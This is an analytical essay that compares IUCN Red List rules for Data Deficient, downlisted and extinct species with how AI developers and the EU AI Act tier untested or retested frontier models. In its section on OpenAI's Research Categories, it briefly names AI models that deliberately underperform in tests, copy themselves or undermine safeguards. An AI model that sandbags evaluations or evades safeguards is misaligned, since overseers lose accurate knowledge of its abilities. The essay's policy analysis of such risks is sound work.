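The share of assessed species labelled Data Deficient rose at first but has fallen over the last decade. Akçakaya and colleagues think the fall is probably due to better data and clearer guidance on when to use the label. *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* counted 16,355 Data Deficient species among 112,432, or 15%, and *Prioritizing the Reassessment of Data-deficient Species on the IUCN Red List* puts the share at 14%.

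The overall share of Data Deficient species on the Red List also depends on which groups assessors assess. *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* (Sayer, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) reported that 23% of the freshwater fishes, dragonflies, damselflies, crabs, crayfishes and shrimps it examined were Data Deficient, compared with 10% of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles. A large project on a well-studied group could therefore lower the overall share even if no one learned more about any Data Deficient species.

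### What Data Deficient species turn out to be

Several teams have used machine learning to predict which Data Deficient species are threatened. They train a model on species whose category is known, then apply it to the others. Bland and colleagues did this for land mammals in 2015 and predicted that 64% of the Data Deficient ones were threatened.

Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened by extinction*, covered many more groups. They trained a model on about three quarters of 28,363 species with known categories and tested it on the rest. They chose its inputs, such as range size and the human pressures within the range, from more than 400 candidates. They applied the model to 7,699 Data Deficient species that had range maps. It predicted that 56% of them were threatened, compared with 28% of the species with known categories.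 Among the Data Deficient species, the predicted share was 85% for amphibians, 61% for mammals and 26% for sharks and rays.

In the first test, the model was right about 85% of species. When it predicted that a species was safe, it was correct more than 90% of the time, but only 60% to 67% of the species it called threatened really were. Because only a quarter of the species in the test were threatened, even a modest error rate among the safe ones produced enough false alarms to lower that share.

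A later Red List update provided a better test, because assessors had by then moved 123 formerly Data Deficient species into other categories. The model was right about 94 of them, or 76%. It had predicted that 63 were threatened, and 62 turned out to be. Its 15 false alarms and 14 misses almost cancelled out, so its estimate of the share of threatened species was far more accurate than its predictions for individual species. The 123 species may not be typical of those that remain Data Deficient, because enough information had become available for assessors to classify them.

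Other methods give quite different estimates. *Applying habitat and population‐density models to land‐cover time series* predicted that only 22% of Data Deficient mammals and 19% of Data Deficient birds were threatened. Its mammal predictions matched earlier researchers' predictions in just 57% of cases. The method may explain part of the gap, since a model based on land-cover change can easily miss hunting or disease.

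Borgelt and colleagues predicted that 59% of Data Deficient reptiles were threatened, compared with 29% in *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* and 19% in an earlier study of 292 land species. *Automated assessment* also predicted that 26% of Not Evaluated reptiles were threatened, compared with 21% of those with known categories. In *Effectiveness of South Africa's network of protected areas*, the model placed 33 of 79 Data Deficient plants (42%) in threatened categories and about half in Least Concern.

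It is clearly wrong to assume that Data Deficient species are safe. Whether most of them are predicted to be threatened depends on the group and the model. These predictions are most useful for deciding which species experts should look at first, and they have not replaced the experts. *Inferring the extinction risk of marine fish to inform global conservation priorities* reports no known case, as of 2024, of an automated prediction entering an official Red List assessment.

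### What the label costs a species

Funders tend to support work on threatened species over work on species of unknown status, according to *The Current Status of the World's Primates*. A species can therefore stay Data Deficient because nobody funds the surveys needed to assess it. A manager who doesn't know whether a population is shrinking also can't tell whether to intervene.

Statistics often omit Data Deficient species as well. The Red List Index, which tracks changes in extinction risk, leaves them out. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* argues that such omissions undermine reports on progress towards international biodiversity targets. But adding predicted categories for these species barely changed the index for the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean, because the poorly known sharks and rays there are similar in size to the well-known ones and live at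 similar depths. The paper warns against expecting the same result in less-studied regions.

Abolishing the Data Deficient label would make matters worse, because assessors would have to guess. A species wrongly listed as Least Concern would attract even less attention than one marked as unknown. If assessors guessed too high, the number of species listed as threatened would jump without any change in the wild, and some conservation money would go to species that don't need it. A list of Data Deficient species at least shows where surveys are needed.

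Funders can also act without waiting for a new category. *The Current Status of the World's Primates* suggests prioritizing Data Deficient primates that live in a single country, are found in Madagascar or Asia, and face the threats that best predict a high-risk category. One candidate is the Lariang tarsier of Indonesia. A funder that reasonably suspects the species is threatened can pay for research and protection while it remains accurately listed as Data Deficient.

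### Three estimates of the share threatened

If some species in a group are Data Deficient, nobody knows exactly what share of the group is threatened, so IUCN (2016) gives three figures for that share. Let *N* be the number of assessed species that still exist, *T* the number threatened and *D* the number that are Data Deficient.

| Estimate | Formula | Assumption about Data Deficient species |
|---|---|---|
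| Lower | *T* / *N* | None are threatened |
| Middle | *T* / (*N* − *D*) | They are threatened as often as the others |
| Upper | (*T* + *D*) / *N* | All are threatened |

IUCN calls the middle figure the best estimate and recommends it for reports that give a single number. For amphibians in 2016, the three figures were 32%, 42% and 56%. For the freshwater animals that Sayer and colleagues studied, the figures were 18%, 24% and 42%.

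The middle estimate can mislead when few species have known categories. In 2016, one of the world's four horseshoe crab species was threatened and the other three were Data Deficient. The lower estimate was 25%, but the middle and upper estimates were both 100%, because the only species with a known category was threatened. The middle estimate may also be too low for some groups. *Green Plants in the Red* points out that many Data Deficient plants are poorly known because they have small ranges or populations, which also makes them more likely to be threatened.

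The same formulas work for AI models. In an invented set of 100 models, 20 are over a capability threshold, 50 are under it and 30 are untested. The lower estimate is 20 / 100, or 20%, the middle one is 20 / 70, or about 29%, and the upper one is 50 / 100, or 50%. A company could accurately say that testers have found 20% of the models to be over the threshold, and a critic that as many as 50% may be.

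With AI models, it is hard to guess whether the middle estimate is too high or too low. If developers test their strongest models first, the untested ones are weaker and the true share is closer to 20%. If developers avoid tests they expect to bring bad news, the true share is closer to 50%. Anyone reporting on such a set should publish all three figures.

They should also explain why the 30 models have no result. IUCN calculates these percentages only for groups in which assessors have evaluated at least 80% of species. If nobody had tried to test the 30 models, they would be like Not Evaluated species, and coverage would be 70%, too low to publish a percentage under IUCN's rule. If testers had tried but couldn't reach a conclusion, the models would be like Data Deficient species, and the three estimates would apply.

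### Untested dangers and untested models

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the areas of danger that the company leaves without tiers Research Categories. The first list covered models that act independently over long periods, deliberately underperform in tests, copy themselves and adapt without human help, or undermine safeguards, as well as nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI said it was working on tests for these areas and on descriptions of how the harm could occur.

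A Research Category only partly resembles Data Deficient, because it describes a kind of danger rather than a particular model. It is as if IUCN had announced that it couldn't yet assess any species for the effects of a new disease. No model receives a "not enough evidence" rating for, say, copying itself, so outsiders can't count how many models are in doubt. The label also doesn't distinguish between areas that miss OpenAI's conditions because nobody can measure the danger well and areas that miss them because the danger isn't new or plausible enough. Flags like IUCN's would show which reason applied.

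Some models go untested even in areas where tests exist. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish a safety policy for advanced models, but METR could find only twelve such policies. Nine of the twelve specified when or how often the developer would test its models, and seven committed the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities. These figures are only a rough guide to how many models have been properly examined, because a company without a policy may still run tests and one with a policy may run poor ones.

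The result of a weak test can be mistaken for knowledge of what a model can do. Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each hacking task, with no tools, and the model fails them all. The developer might record the model as below the threshold. Under rules like IUCN's, the failures would count as too little evidence unless the developer could explain why more attempts and access to tools wouldn't have changed the result.

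Outsiders can help most with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Testers don't need the developer's permission, and they can train away a model's refusals to see what it can do without them. But somebody still has to pay for the work, and people keep producing modified versions that nobody has examined. Some uploads may be renamed copies of a model that testers already know, much like a bird "species" that turns out to be another species' young. Others may come with no record of their training. The most serious drawback is that the developer can't recall the copies if testers find a dangerous ability after release.

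### Which schemes presume that an untested model is safe

Few AI policies have a formal status such as "untested" or "unknown". What happens to a model without a clear result depends on how the rule for safeguards is worded.

| Scheme | What triggers safeguards or duties | A model without a clear test result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's policy | Evaluations "demonstrate" that the model has crossed a threshold | In effect, below the threshold |
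| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The model reaches High or Critical | Not settled by that wording; OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before confirming the tier |
| Anthropic's May 2025 policy | Testing fails to show that the model is far enough below a threshold | Gets the stricter safeguards |
| Magic's policy | The company is about to deploy a frontier coding model | Magic must first develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities |
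| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | In the higher class if over that figure; otherwise outside it unless the Commission adds it |

Amazon's wording comes closest to treating "not tested" as "below the threshold", although METR lists Amazon among the companies that commit both to a testing schedule and to drawing out a model's full abilities. The wording would matter if tests gave ambiguous results, because nothing would yet have been demonstrated.

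The European rule is unusual because a developer can apply it using only the training figures, without testing what the model can do. The developer therefore gains nothing by failing to run an evaluation.

### Choosing a default

For most AI, it makes sense to presume that untested models belong in the lower tier. A program that sorts holiday photos doesn't need to be tested for skill with biological weapons, and requiring such a test would waste money and drive away small developers. But for advanced models, the same presumption rewards developers that test little.

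Presuming the higher tier, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did, reverses that incentive and protects the public while the evidence is missing. But if a scheme applied this rule to every model, its top tier would fill with harmless ones, and people would learn to ignore it. A university team that couldn't afford the tests would also face the same duties as a company with a dangerous model.

The base rate among similar models can help decide which tier to presume for an untested model. If the cut-off is 10%, a developer or regulator should presume the higher tier whenever the model's chance of belonging there is greater than that. In the invented set of 100 models, 29% of the tested ones were over the threshold, so an untested model that resembled them should go in the higher tier. If only one in 500 comparable models had ever crossed the threshold, it should go in the lower tier. Training compute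 is a reasonable way to decide which models are comparable, because developers know it before they run any tests.

A scheme could also give untested models a separate status, with a deadline for leaving it. A count of dangerous models would then no longer include models that nobody had examined. The Red List has such a status, Data Deficient, but sets no date by which a species must leave it, and for many species a date would be pointless. One of IUCN's hypothetical examples is a fish collected in 1930 "one day west of Andapa", in Madagascar. Even with unlimited money, researchers might never find the exact place. A model, by contrast, is stored on a server, and testers mainly need access, computing power and time.

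The deadline would need two further rules to work. While a test is pending, the developer should protect the model as if it were in the higher tier, at least where the base rate is high enough to justify this. If the deadline passes without an adequate test, the model should move into the higher tier automatically. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive to leave their models untested. For an open-weight model, the deadline has to fall before release.

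This arrangement suits advanced models best, and the simple presumption of safety can remain for the rest. The arrangement doesn't work when no adequate test exists, as OpenAI found with its Research Categories. A developer can't meet a deadline for measuring something that nobody knows how to measure, and putting every model in the top tier for that reason wouldn't show which ones were more dangerous. In such cases, the scheme should record the danger as unmeasured, say why, and name someone responsible for developing a test.

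## Moving something up or down

A species keeps its Red List category only until an assessor finds a reason to change it. IUCN has different rules for different kinds of change:

- **To a higher-risk category**: the assessor moves the species without delay.
- **To a lower-risk category**: the species must have met none of the criteria for the higher category for at least five years.
- **To correct a mistake**: the assessor moves the species without delay, but has to check it against all the criteria again.

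The five years begin when the species stopped meeting the criteria, which may be long before the assessment. Suppose a bird is Endangered only because it had fewer than 250 mature individuals, and its population passed that number in 2019. From 2024, an assessor can move it to a lower category. If nobody knows when the population passed 250, the five years begin with the current assessment. After conservationists release a species that is Extinct in the Wild, it keeps that category for five years or until the released population produces viable offspring, whichever takes longer.

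The delay stops a category from changing with every count. A population with successive counts of 240, 260, 245 and 265 would switch between Endangered and Vulnerable three times if the rule were the same in both directions. With the delay, it stays Endangered. But a species that has really recovered keeps too high a category for a few years. A delay in the other direction would usually do more harm, because the species could decline further before anyone acted.

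### Recording why a category changed

Assessors must also record a reason for every change. A genuine change means the species' situation has improved or worsened. All other changes come from revisions to what people know about the species or how they classify it.

| Recorded reason | Genuine? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recent change | Yes | The species' situation changed after the last assessment |
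| Earlier change | Yes | The situation changed before the last assessment, but assessors have only now detected it |
| New information | No | Better data, such as a more accurate count, became available |
| Taxonomy | No | Biologists split the species, merged it with another or stopped recognising it |
| Revised criteria | No | IUCN changed the rules |
| Misread criteria | No | The earlier assessor misunderstood the rules |
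| Incorrect data | No | The earlier assessor used wrong data, for example about another species |
| Other | No | For example, the assessor's attitude to uncertainty changed |

The Mauritius kestrel's move from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 1994 was genuine, because its population had grown from eight pairs to between 56 and 68 in about six years. The Montserrat oriole's move from Near Threatened to Critically Endangered in 2000 was also genuine, because volcanic eruptions had destroyed two-thirds of its remaining habitat.

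Many category changes have more than one cause. IUCN counts a change as genuine only if the real improvement or decline was enough on its own to cross the threshold. In its example, two hypothetical species were Endangered with 150 mature individuals each. Both now have an estimated 400, above the limit of 250 for Endangered. The first species' known population grew to 350, and surveyors found another 50 individuals elsewhere. Growth alone took it past 250, so the change is genuine. The second species' known population grew only to 200, and surveyors found another 200. Without that discovery it would still be Endangered, so IUCN records the reason as new information.

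The distinction matters most for the Red List Index, which governments use to measure progress towards international biodiversity targets. If the index counted every change of category, a change that came only from a better survey could look like a recovery.

To calculate the index, analysts give each species a weight: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for extinct. If *S* is the sum of the weights and *N* the number of species, the index is 1 − *S* / (5*N*). It is 1 when every species is Least Concern and 0 when all are extinct.

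Suppose a group of ten species has five in Least Concern, two in Near Threatened, two in Vulnerable and one in Endangered. The weights add up to 9, so the index is 1 − 9/50, or 0.82. Ten years later, one of the Vulnerable species has declined and is now Endangered. Surveyors have also found more of the original Endangered species, so it has moved to Vulnerable. The weights still add up to 9, and an index based on the published categories would stay at 0.82.

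But the second species had been Vulnerable all along, so analysts correct its first category, which raises the starting index to 0.84. The index then falls to 0.82, reflecting the only real change, a decline.

Analysts also assign a genuine change to the period when it happened. Assessors moved the Ethiopian bush-crow from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, but the data suggested that its ten-year decline had first exceeded 50% sometime between 1994 and 2000. The index therefore shows the change in that period.

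### Assessments that go out of date

Categories stay accurate only if somebody reassesses the species. Henry, Santini and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the probability of meeting IUCN Red List criteria to support reassessments*, count an assessment as up to date if it is less than ten years old. Re:wild's *One-fourth of IUCN Red List species assessments are out of date* estimates that 26% of assessments, or roughly 42,000, were out of date when the list held about 160,000 species. The conservation organisation explains that the volunteers who do most of the work can't keep up.

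A species keeps its category even after the assessment goes out of date. That is why some species were still listed as "conservation dependent" in 2024, more than 20 years after IUCN dropped that category. Readers therefore need to check the date of an assessment as well as the category.

Re:wild describes a tool that helps assessors decide which amphibians to reassess first. It predicts each species' category from recent data and flags species whose published category doesn't match. One flagged frog, from a single mountain chain in Brazil, had been listed as Near Threatened because somebody had misapplied the criteria. Assessors have since moved it to Endangered. But in many cases where the tool rated a species as safer than its published category, the experts' judgment was more accurate. The tool also left out disease, although a fungus has been one of the main causes of amphibian declines.

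Henry and colleagues built models that predict which criterion a bird species is likely to meet, so an assessor knows what to check. These models identified more of the threatened species than a model that predicted only the category, but were worse at identifying safe ones. That is a reasonable trade-off when experts make the final decision.

### The snow leopard

In 2017 IUCN moved the snow leopard from Endangered to Vulnerable, mainly because it had found a mistake in the previous assessment. In 2008 assessors had listed the species under criterion C1, which for Endangered requires fewer than 2,500 mature individuals and a decline of at least 20% over two generations. According to IUCN, as quoted by ScienceAlert, the assessors had used the effective population size, a genetic measure, instead of the number of mature individuals. They had halved an adult population of 4,080 to get 2,040.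 The full 4,080 was too many for Endangered, so the species should have been listed as Vulnerable in 2008.

Atlas Obscura's *Snow Leopards Are Finally No Longer Listed as Endangered* reports that IUCN also had new information, and now expected the population to decline by at least 10% over three generations, or about 23 years, much more slowly than previously estimated. IUCN recorded the change in category as non-genuine because it didn't result from a recovery.

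In *A downlist is not a demotion*, Mallon and Jackson (2017) defended the change. They attributed the higher population estimates mainly to more and better surveys, not to more leopards, and saw little evidence of a significant continuing decline. At a 2008 workshop, experts had judged populations stable or growing in 48% of 69 areas and falling in 22%, with no information for the other 30%. Mallon and Jackson had both co-written the 2008 assessment, so they were arguing to correct their own work.

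Other experts disagreed. According to the Snow Leopard Trust's *Frequently Asked Questions on Snow Leopard's Red List Status*, the people IUCN had invited to reassess the species split into two groups and submitted rival assessments. The Trust's science director, Charudutt Mishra, had been leading the process and wanted to keep the snow leopard listed as Endangered. IUCN's reviewers chose the other group's assessment.

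The Snow Leopard Trust objected that researchers had used reliable methods to count snow leopards in less than 2% of the species' range, mostly where the animals were relatively common. In Pakistan, where researchers had surveyed much more of the habitat, the results suggested fewer than 100 snow leopards and perhaps only 40, compared with an earlier estimate of 200 to 420. The Trust's *Red List status of snow leopard* (2018) announced that Mishra and another researcher, Som Ale, had challenged IUCN's data and assumptions in the journal *Science*.

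The 2008 assessment clearly made a mistake, but correcting it doesn't show that the figure of 4,080 was right. So little of the range had been surveyed that the true number could have been lower. Even with a population below 2,500, though, the species would have qualified as Endangered under C1 only if it was also declining fast enough. The Trust had stronger evidence about the uncertainty of the population estimates than about the rate of decline.

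The Trust also argued that IUCN shouldn't move a species down without conclusive data. IUCN's five-year rule provides some of that caution when a species recovers, but it doesn't apply when IUCN corrects an error. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that wanted to lower a model's tier quickly would have an incentive to call the change a correction, so a scheme should require good evidence that an error occurred.

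Some of the opposition had nothing to do with the data. Mallon and Jackson report comments that it was "not the right time to downlist" and that doing so would send the wrong message. The Trust feared that governments would find it harder to justify protection and that people would use the change to promote trophy hunting. Those fears may have been reasonable, but they aren't evidence about the risk of extinction. Mallon and Jackson partly blame donors that fund only species in the highest categories, because a successful project can then lose its funding. They suggest that donors also fund species whose category has improved because of conservation.

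### The green turtle

The green turtle moved further than the snow leopard, and its move reflected a real recovery. It had been Endangered since 1982, and in October 2025 IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) announced its move to Least Concern. *Green Turtle Recovery* (2026), from the United Nations convention on migratory species (CMS), describes this as the first time an endangered marine turtle had moved to a non-threatened category.

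IUCN estimates that the global population has grown by about 28% since the 1970s. It credits the protection of nesting beaches, limits on harvesting and trade, and fishing nets with an exit for turtles. But the species is still far below its numbers before European colonisation, and it hasn't recovered everywhere. Rguez-Baron, Allen and colleagues, in *The Conservation Status of Green Turtle Populations Worldwide*, give separate categories for 11 subpopulations:

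| Category | Subpopulations |
|---|---|
| Least Concern | North Atlantic, South Atlantic, Central North Pacific, East Indian–West Pacific, Southwest Indian |
| Near Threatened | Central West Pacific, Mediterranean |
| Vulnerable | East Pacific, Southwest Pacific, North Indian |
| Endangered | Central South Pacific |

Four of the 11 subpopulations are still declining. Nesting in the North Indian subpopulation has fallen by 38% since the 1970s, whereas in the South Atlantic it has increased by 188% from historical levels. A growing subpopulation can still be at some risk. Mediterranean nesting has increased by 270% in about 30 years, but the turtles there are isolated and nest on less than 300 kilometres of coast.

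Raine Island in Australia shows how a count of adults can hide a coming decline. According to Inside Climate News' *After Decades of Protections, Green Sea Turtles Have Been Saved*, turtles have made as many as 150,000 nests there in a year, and females still arrive in the same numbers. But rising seas, erosion and hotter sand have sharply reduced the number of eggs that hatch. Bryan Wallace, who coordinates IUCN's marine turtle specialists, calls this "a population time bomb". Green turtles take decades to mature, so the loss of hatchlings won't reduce the number of adults for a long time.

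The global category is defensible because the criteria measure the risk to the whole species, and several large subpopulations are doing well, but it is a poor guide to what any one region needs. In Turks and Caicos, where turtle fishing is still legal, the biologist Katharine Hart told Inside Climate News that the global announcement "takes away part of our leverage to conserve them". Publishing the regional categories alongside the global one would address that problem better than keeping the whole species in Endangered.

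### Declaring a species extinct

Assessors must be especially careful about moving a species to Extinct, because people may then stop protecting it. In 1998 the ornithologist Nigel Collar called giving up on a living species the "Romeo error", after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. Collar's example was the Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird from the Philippine island of Cebu. Biologists assumed it had died out with the island's forests, and the remaining patches of forest received little protection. Observers found the bird alive in 1992.

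IUCN therefore requires exhaustive surveys, at suitable times and throughout the species' historic range, before anyone can presume it extinct. In 2008 it added the tag "Possibly Extinct" for Critically Endangered species that have probably died out. A tagged species stays Critically Endangered, so people still have a reason to look for it and protect its habitat, but researchers can include it in estimates of how many species have been lost. Akçakaya and colleagues note that since 2019 the guidelines have also included methods for inferring extinction from the threats a species faced and from its record of sightings and surveys.

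Waiting too long to declare a species extinct also causes problems. Conservationists may spend money looking for a species that no longer exists, and official figures may understate the number of extinctions. The species that moved to Extinct in October 2025 included the slender-billed curlew, last recorded in 1995, and a relative of the ebony tree, last recorded in the early 1850s.

In a 2017 paper, Akçakaya and several colleagues proposed weighing the harm from both possible errors when deciding whether to list a species as extinct. A simple version of the calculation works like the earlier one for choosing an AI tier. If listing a living species as extinct is nine times as harmful as listing an extinct one as living, the assessor needs to be at least 90% sure that the species is extinct.

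An AI developer should be just as careful about treating a retired model as gone. Ending access to the model doesn't remove the risk if somebody has stolen its weights, and nobody can confirm that the last copy of an open-weight model has disappeared.

### Written rules for moving AI down

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has explicit rules for moving models and uses of AI to a lower class. Under Article 52, a developer can ask the European Commission to reconsider its designation of a model as having systemic risk. The developer must wait at least six months after the designation and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

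This delay is weaker than the Red List's five-year requirement. A species has to stay below the higher category's thresholds for the whole period, but a developer only has to wait before presenting its evidence. It could apply on the first permitted day with test results from the previous week. The Commission can still refuse, so the rule's strictness depends on how much evidence officials demand.

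A designated model can qualify for a lower class because of a real change, such as a fall in the number of businesses and individuals that use it, which the Commission may consider. But the amount of computation a developer used to train a particular model can't fall, so a model over the computation threshold will stay over it unless legislators or the Commission change the threshold or somebody finds a mistake in the calculation.

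Article 7 lets the Commission add or remove high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. It can remove a use if the use no longer poses significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removal wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. There is no minimum waiting period. Adding a use requires the same kind of legal act as removing one, and the European Parliament or the Council can object to either. Additions are therefore not automatically faster than removals, whereas they would be under the Red List's rules.

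Company policies tend to give more detail on when to test a model than on when to lower its tier. Google DeepMind's framework has no rule for moving a model down. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before it first releases it outside Google. After further training, staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed version, using information such as its size and scores on general tests. They repeat the full assessment if the model has become meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for considering its risk acceptable.

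Retesting at Google DeepMind therefore depends mainly on changes to the model, not on the time since the last test. The company reviews the framework itself at least once a year, and may update its risk assessment when monitoring after release reveals a problem. But the framework sets no deadline for repeating the danger tests on an unchanged model.

The framework lets Google DeepMind relax a model's protection without changing its capability level. As with residual risk, the company may consider other companies' models, and adjust the security it recommends for a level if those models are similarly capable but less secure. If every developer did this, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

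Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a full assessment once the company had accumulated six months' worth of improvements in training and in methods for drawing out a model's abilities. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it called them provisional, which left room to withdraw them. But outsiders can't tell from that word alone what evidence would justify doing so or how long the company should wait.

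### Why an old test result can be too low

A time limit makes sense because a model can become more useful to an attacker after release even if its weights stay the same. People find better ways to prompt it, give it more computing power, or connect it to software that lets it run programs and check its own work.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google raised a language model's score on a test of school mathematics from 18% to 57% by changing only the prompt. They gave the model a few examples of problems solved step by step, instead of examples that showed only the answers. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues studied many techniques for improving a model after its main training. They estimated that most of these techniques improved test results more than using five times as much computation in training would have.

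Small improvements can add up over a long task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and a model completes each one correctly 95% of the time. If it can't recover from an error, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts. New software that catches some of its mistakes raises the success rate for each step to 98%, and for the whole attack to about 67%. Anyone relying on the original test would underestimate the model's success rate by almost half.

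Google DeepMind allows for some of this by testing models with added software and computing power. But the company acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers do, and testers can't use tools that don't exist yet.

A species can become safer because its population grows, but a model has no equivalent natural recovery. Its inherent risk can fall if the developer retrains it to remove a dangerous ability, or if the people it might harm develop better defences. Otherwise, a move to a lower tier will usually mean that the developer has new information, has changed its rules or has found an error. Most moves down would be more like the snow leopard's than the green turtle's.

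### An illustrative rule and log

An AI scheme could adapt the Red List's rules as follows. The numbers are guesses, chosen to fit the 10% cut-off used earlier for placing a model in a higher tier.

1. Move a model up immediately if there is at least a 10% chance that it belongs in the higher tier.
2. Move it down only if two full assessments, at least six months apart, both put that chance below 5%. An outside team must do the second one with the best tools then available.
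3. Correct an error immediately, but only after a different team has repeated all the tests and the developer has published what went wrong.
4. Treat every assessment as out of date after six months. If a model in a lower tier has no new assessment within another three months, move it up until it does.
5. Record one main reason for each change.

The gap between 10% and 5% keeps small changes in an estimate from moving a model back and forth between tiers. Six months is much shorter than the Red List's five years because AI tools improve quickly, but it still gives outsiders time to find abilities that the first testers missed. The third rule closes the loophole of calling every move down a correction. The fourth applies the earlier deadline for untested models to models with outdated tests as well.

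The log below applies these rules to an invented company with four products. The company starts with the earlier criterion for new flaws, which puts a model in the top tier if it finds and exploits ten. In July the company raises that number to 20. Every model that finds and exploits enough flaws for the top tier also meets the criterion's condition on the number of programs.

| Month | Product and move | Evidence | Recorded reason | Genuine? |
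|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Main assistant: middle to top | A new model replaces the old one and finds 32 flaws; the old one found 4 | New model | Yes |
| April | Small assistant: middle to top | With better tools, the same model finds 24 flaws instead of 6 | Better test | No |
| July | Research assistant: top to middle | The model found 11 flaws in each of two assessments, and the threshold is now 20 | Changed threshold | No |
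| September | Coding assistant: top to middle | Testers had counted some flaws several times; the correct total is 7, not 26 | Corrected error | No |

In April the company also uses the better tools to retest its other models, including the old main assistant, but none of them changes tier. In September a second team repeats all the tests on the coding assistant before the company moves it down.

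According to the tiers published at the time, the company began the year with two products in the top tier. The number rose to three in January and four in April, then fell to three in July and two in September. Comparing only the start and end of the year would not show these changes.

Analysts could correct the earlier entries, as they do for the Red List Index. Judged by the new threshold and the better evidence, only the small assistant was in the top tier at the start of the year. The main assistant joined it in January, and both stayed there. The top tier therefore grew from one product to two, entirely because of the new model.

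## Checking whether things are placed too high or too low

Critics have accused the Red List of exaggerating the danger to some species and overlooking many others that are in danger. Both accusations are hard to test, partly because people try to save listed species.

### The hawksbill turtle

The best-known case of alleged category inflation is the hawksbill, a tropical sea turtle that people have long hunted for its shell. IUCN listed it as Critically Endangered in 1996 and again in 2008, because its numbers had fallen by more than 80% over three generations. Hawksbills mature so slowly that the 2008 assessors measured this decline over 105 years in the Atlantic and 135 in the Indo-Pacific. Yet the species still lived throughout the tropics. A US government review in 2007 estimated that more than 20,000 females nested each year. Most females skip at least a year between nesting seasons,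 so the total number of adults was considerably higher.

The zoologist Nicholas Mrosovsky attacked the hawksbill turtle's listing in a 1997 letter to *Nature*, *IUCN's credibility critically endangered*, complaining that IUCN had published no documentation for it. Two turtle specialists published a justification in 1999. Grahame Webb, a crocodile biologist, took up the case again in *The dilemma of accuracy in IUCN Red List categories* (2008). People who read that a species faces an "extremely high risk of extinction" expect it to disappear soon, which is hard to believe of an animal so numerous and widespread. Mrosovsky and Webb were both sympathetic to regulated harvests of hawksbills, so they cared about the policy as well as the science.

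Simple arithmetic supports them. A fall of 80% in 105 years is about 1.5% a year. If a population of 100,000 adults kept shrinking at that rate, about 22,000 would be left after a century. To be Critically Endangered under Criterion E, a long-lived species must have at least a 50% chance of extinction within that time, and this projection falls far short of that.

Defenders of criterion A reply that it was never meant to match the probabilities in criterion E. A long-lived animal also recovers slowly, so a steep loss leaves it exposed for decades to later threats, such as hotter nesting beaches or a revival of the shell trade, which are left out of a projection that assumes a steady trend.

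The critics have the stronger argument about wording, because "extremely high risk of extinction" poorly describes a species that would probably survive the century if it kept declining at its past rate. But the same evidence doesn't show that the hawksbill was safe, and a critic who wanted it listed as Endangered or Vulnerable would still be placing it in a threatened category.

### Fish that people catch on purpose

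In 1996 IUCN listed the Atlantic cod and the haddock as Vulnerable and the southern bluefin tuna as Critically Endangered. Fishing fleets were still landing more than a million tonnes of cod a year. Complaints about these listings reached IUCN's World Conservation Congress that year, and Akçakaya and colleagues trace the 2001 revision of the criteria to those complaints.

Fishery managers often reduce a stock deliberately, because the remaining fish have more food and the stock grows faster. If they reduced a stock to 40% of its natural size within three generations and held it there, it was Endangered under the 1994 criteria, the same category as a stock that had declined by 60% and was still collapsing. The 2001 revision introduced the higher thresholds of criterion A1, for declines whose causes are reversible, understood and over. If the managed stock meets those conditions, it is only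 Vulnerable, and a stock that met them after a 45% decline wouldn't count as threatened.

In *Extinction risk and overfishing* (2012), Trevor Davies and Julia Baum later checked whether the Red List exaggerates the threat to marine fish. They compared its categories with fishery scientists' own assessments of 166 fish populations. The two agreed in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on which fishery limit was used. They found no bias towards overstating the threat, and few populations were at opposite extremes of the two systems. This is fairly good evidence that the Red List does not generally exaggerate the threat to marine fish, though the two systems disagreed on 19% to 29% of the populations, so there is still room to dispute the rating of a particular fish.

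### Species that the criteria might miss

The marine ecologist Graham Edgar made the opposite criticism in *IUCN Red List criteria fail to recognise most threatened and extinct species* (2025). Like earlier critics, he is concerned that nobody has data on population sizes or trends for many fishes, invertebrates and plants.

Akçakaya and colleagues reply that assessors don't need those data, because they can use range maps under criterion B or infer a decline from deforestation or the growth of a fishery. Under part of criterion D, a species with a very small range also qualifies if a plausible threat could quickly drive it extinct.

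Edgar also suggested measuring all declines over a fixed period instead of three generations. Akçakaya and colleagues object that this would understate the risk to long-lived species. For example, a hawksbill population declining by 1.5% a year would lose only 14% in ten years, too little for any threatened category. Edgar thinks the Red List misses too many threatened species, but this change could remove the hawksbill, whose risk other critics think the list exaggerates.

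The reply is right that assessors can assess a species despite missing data, but they haven't assessed most invertebrates. They have covered 29,682 of the well over a million invertebrate species that biologists have named, or less than 3%. Most threatened invertebrates are probably absent from the list for this reason, and rewriting the criteria wouldn't add them.

Natalia Ocampo-Peñuela and colleagues made a narrower criticism in a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*. For 586 forest bird species in six regions, including Madagascar and Sumatra, they used satellite data to remove land without forest or at the wrong elevation from each range map. The Red List classed 18% of the species as threatened. After this correction, 43% had ranges smaller than the size at which comparable species counted as threatened. The researchers concluded that 210 species belonged in a higher category, including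 189 that the Red List didn't consider threatened.

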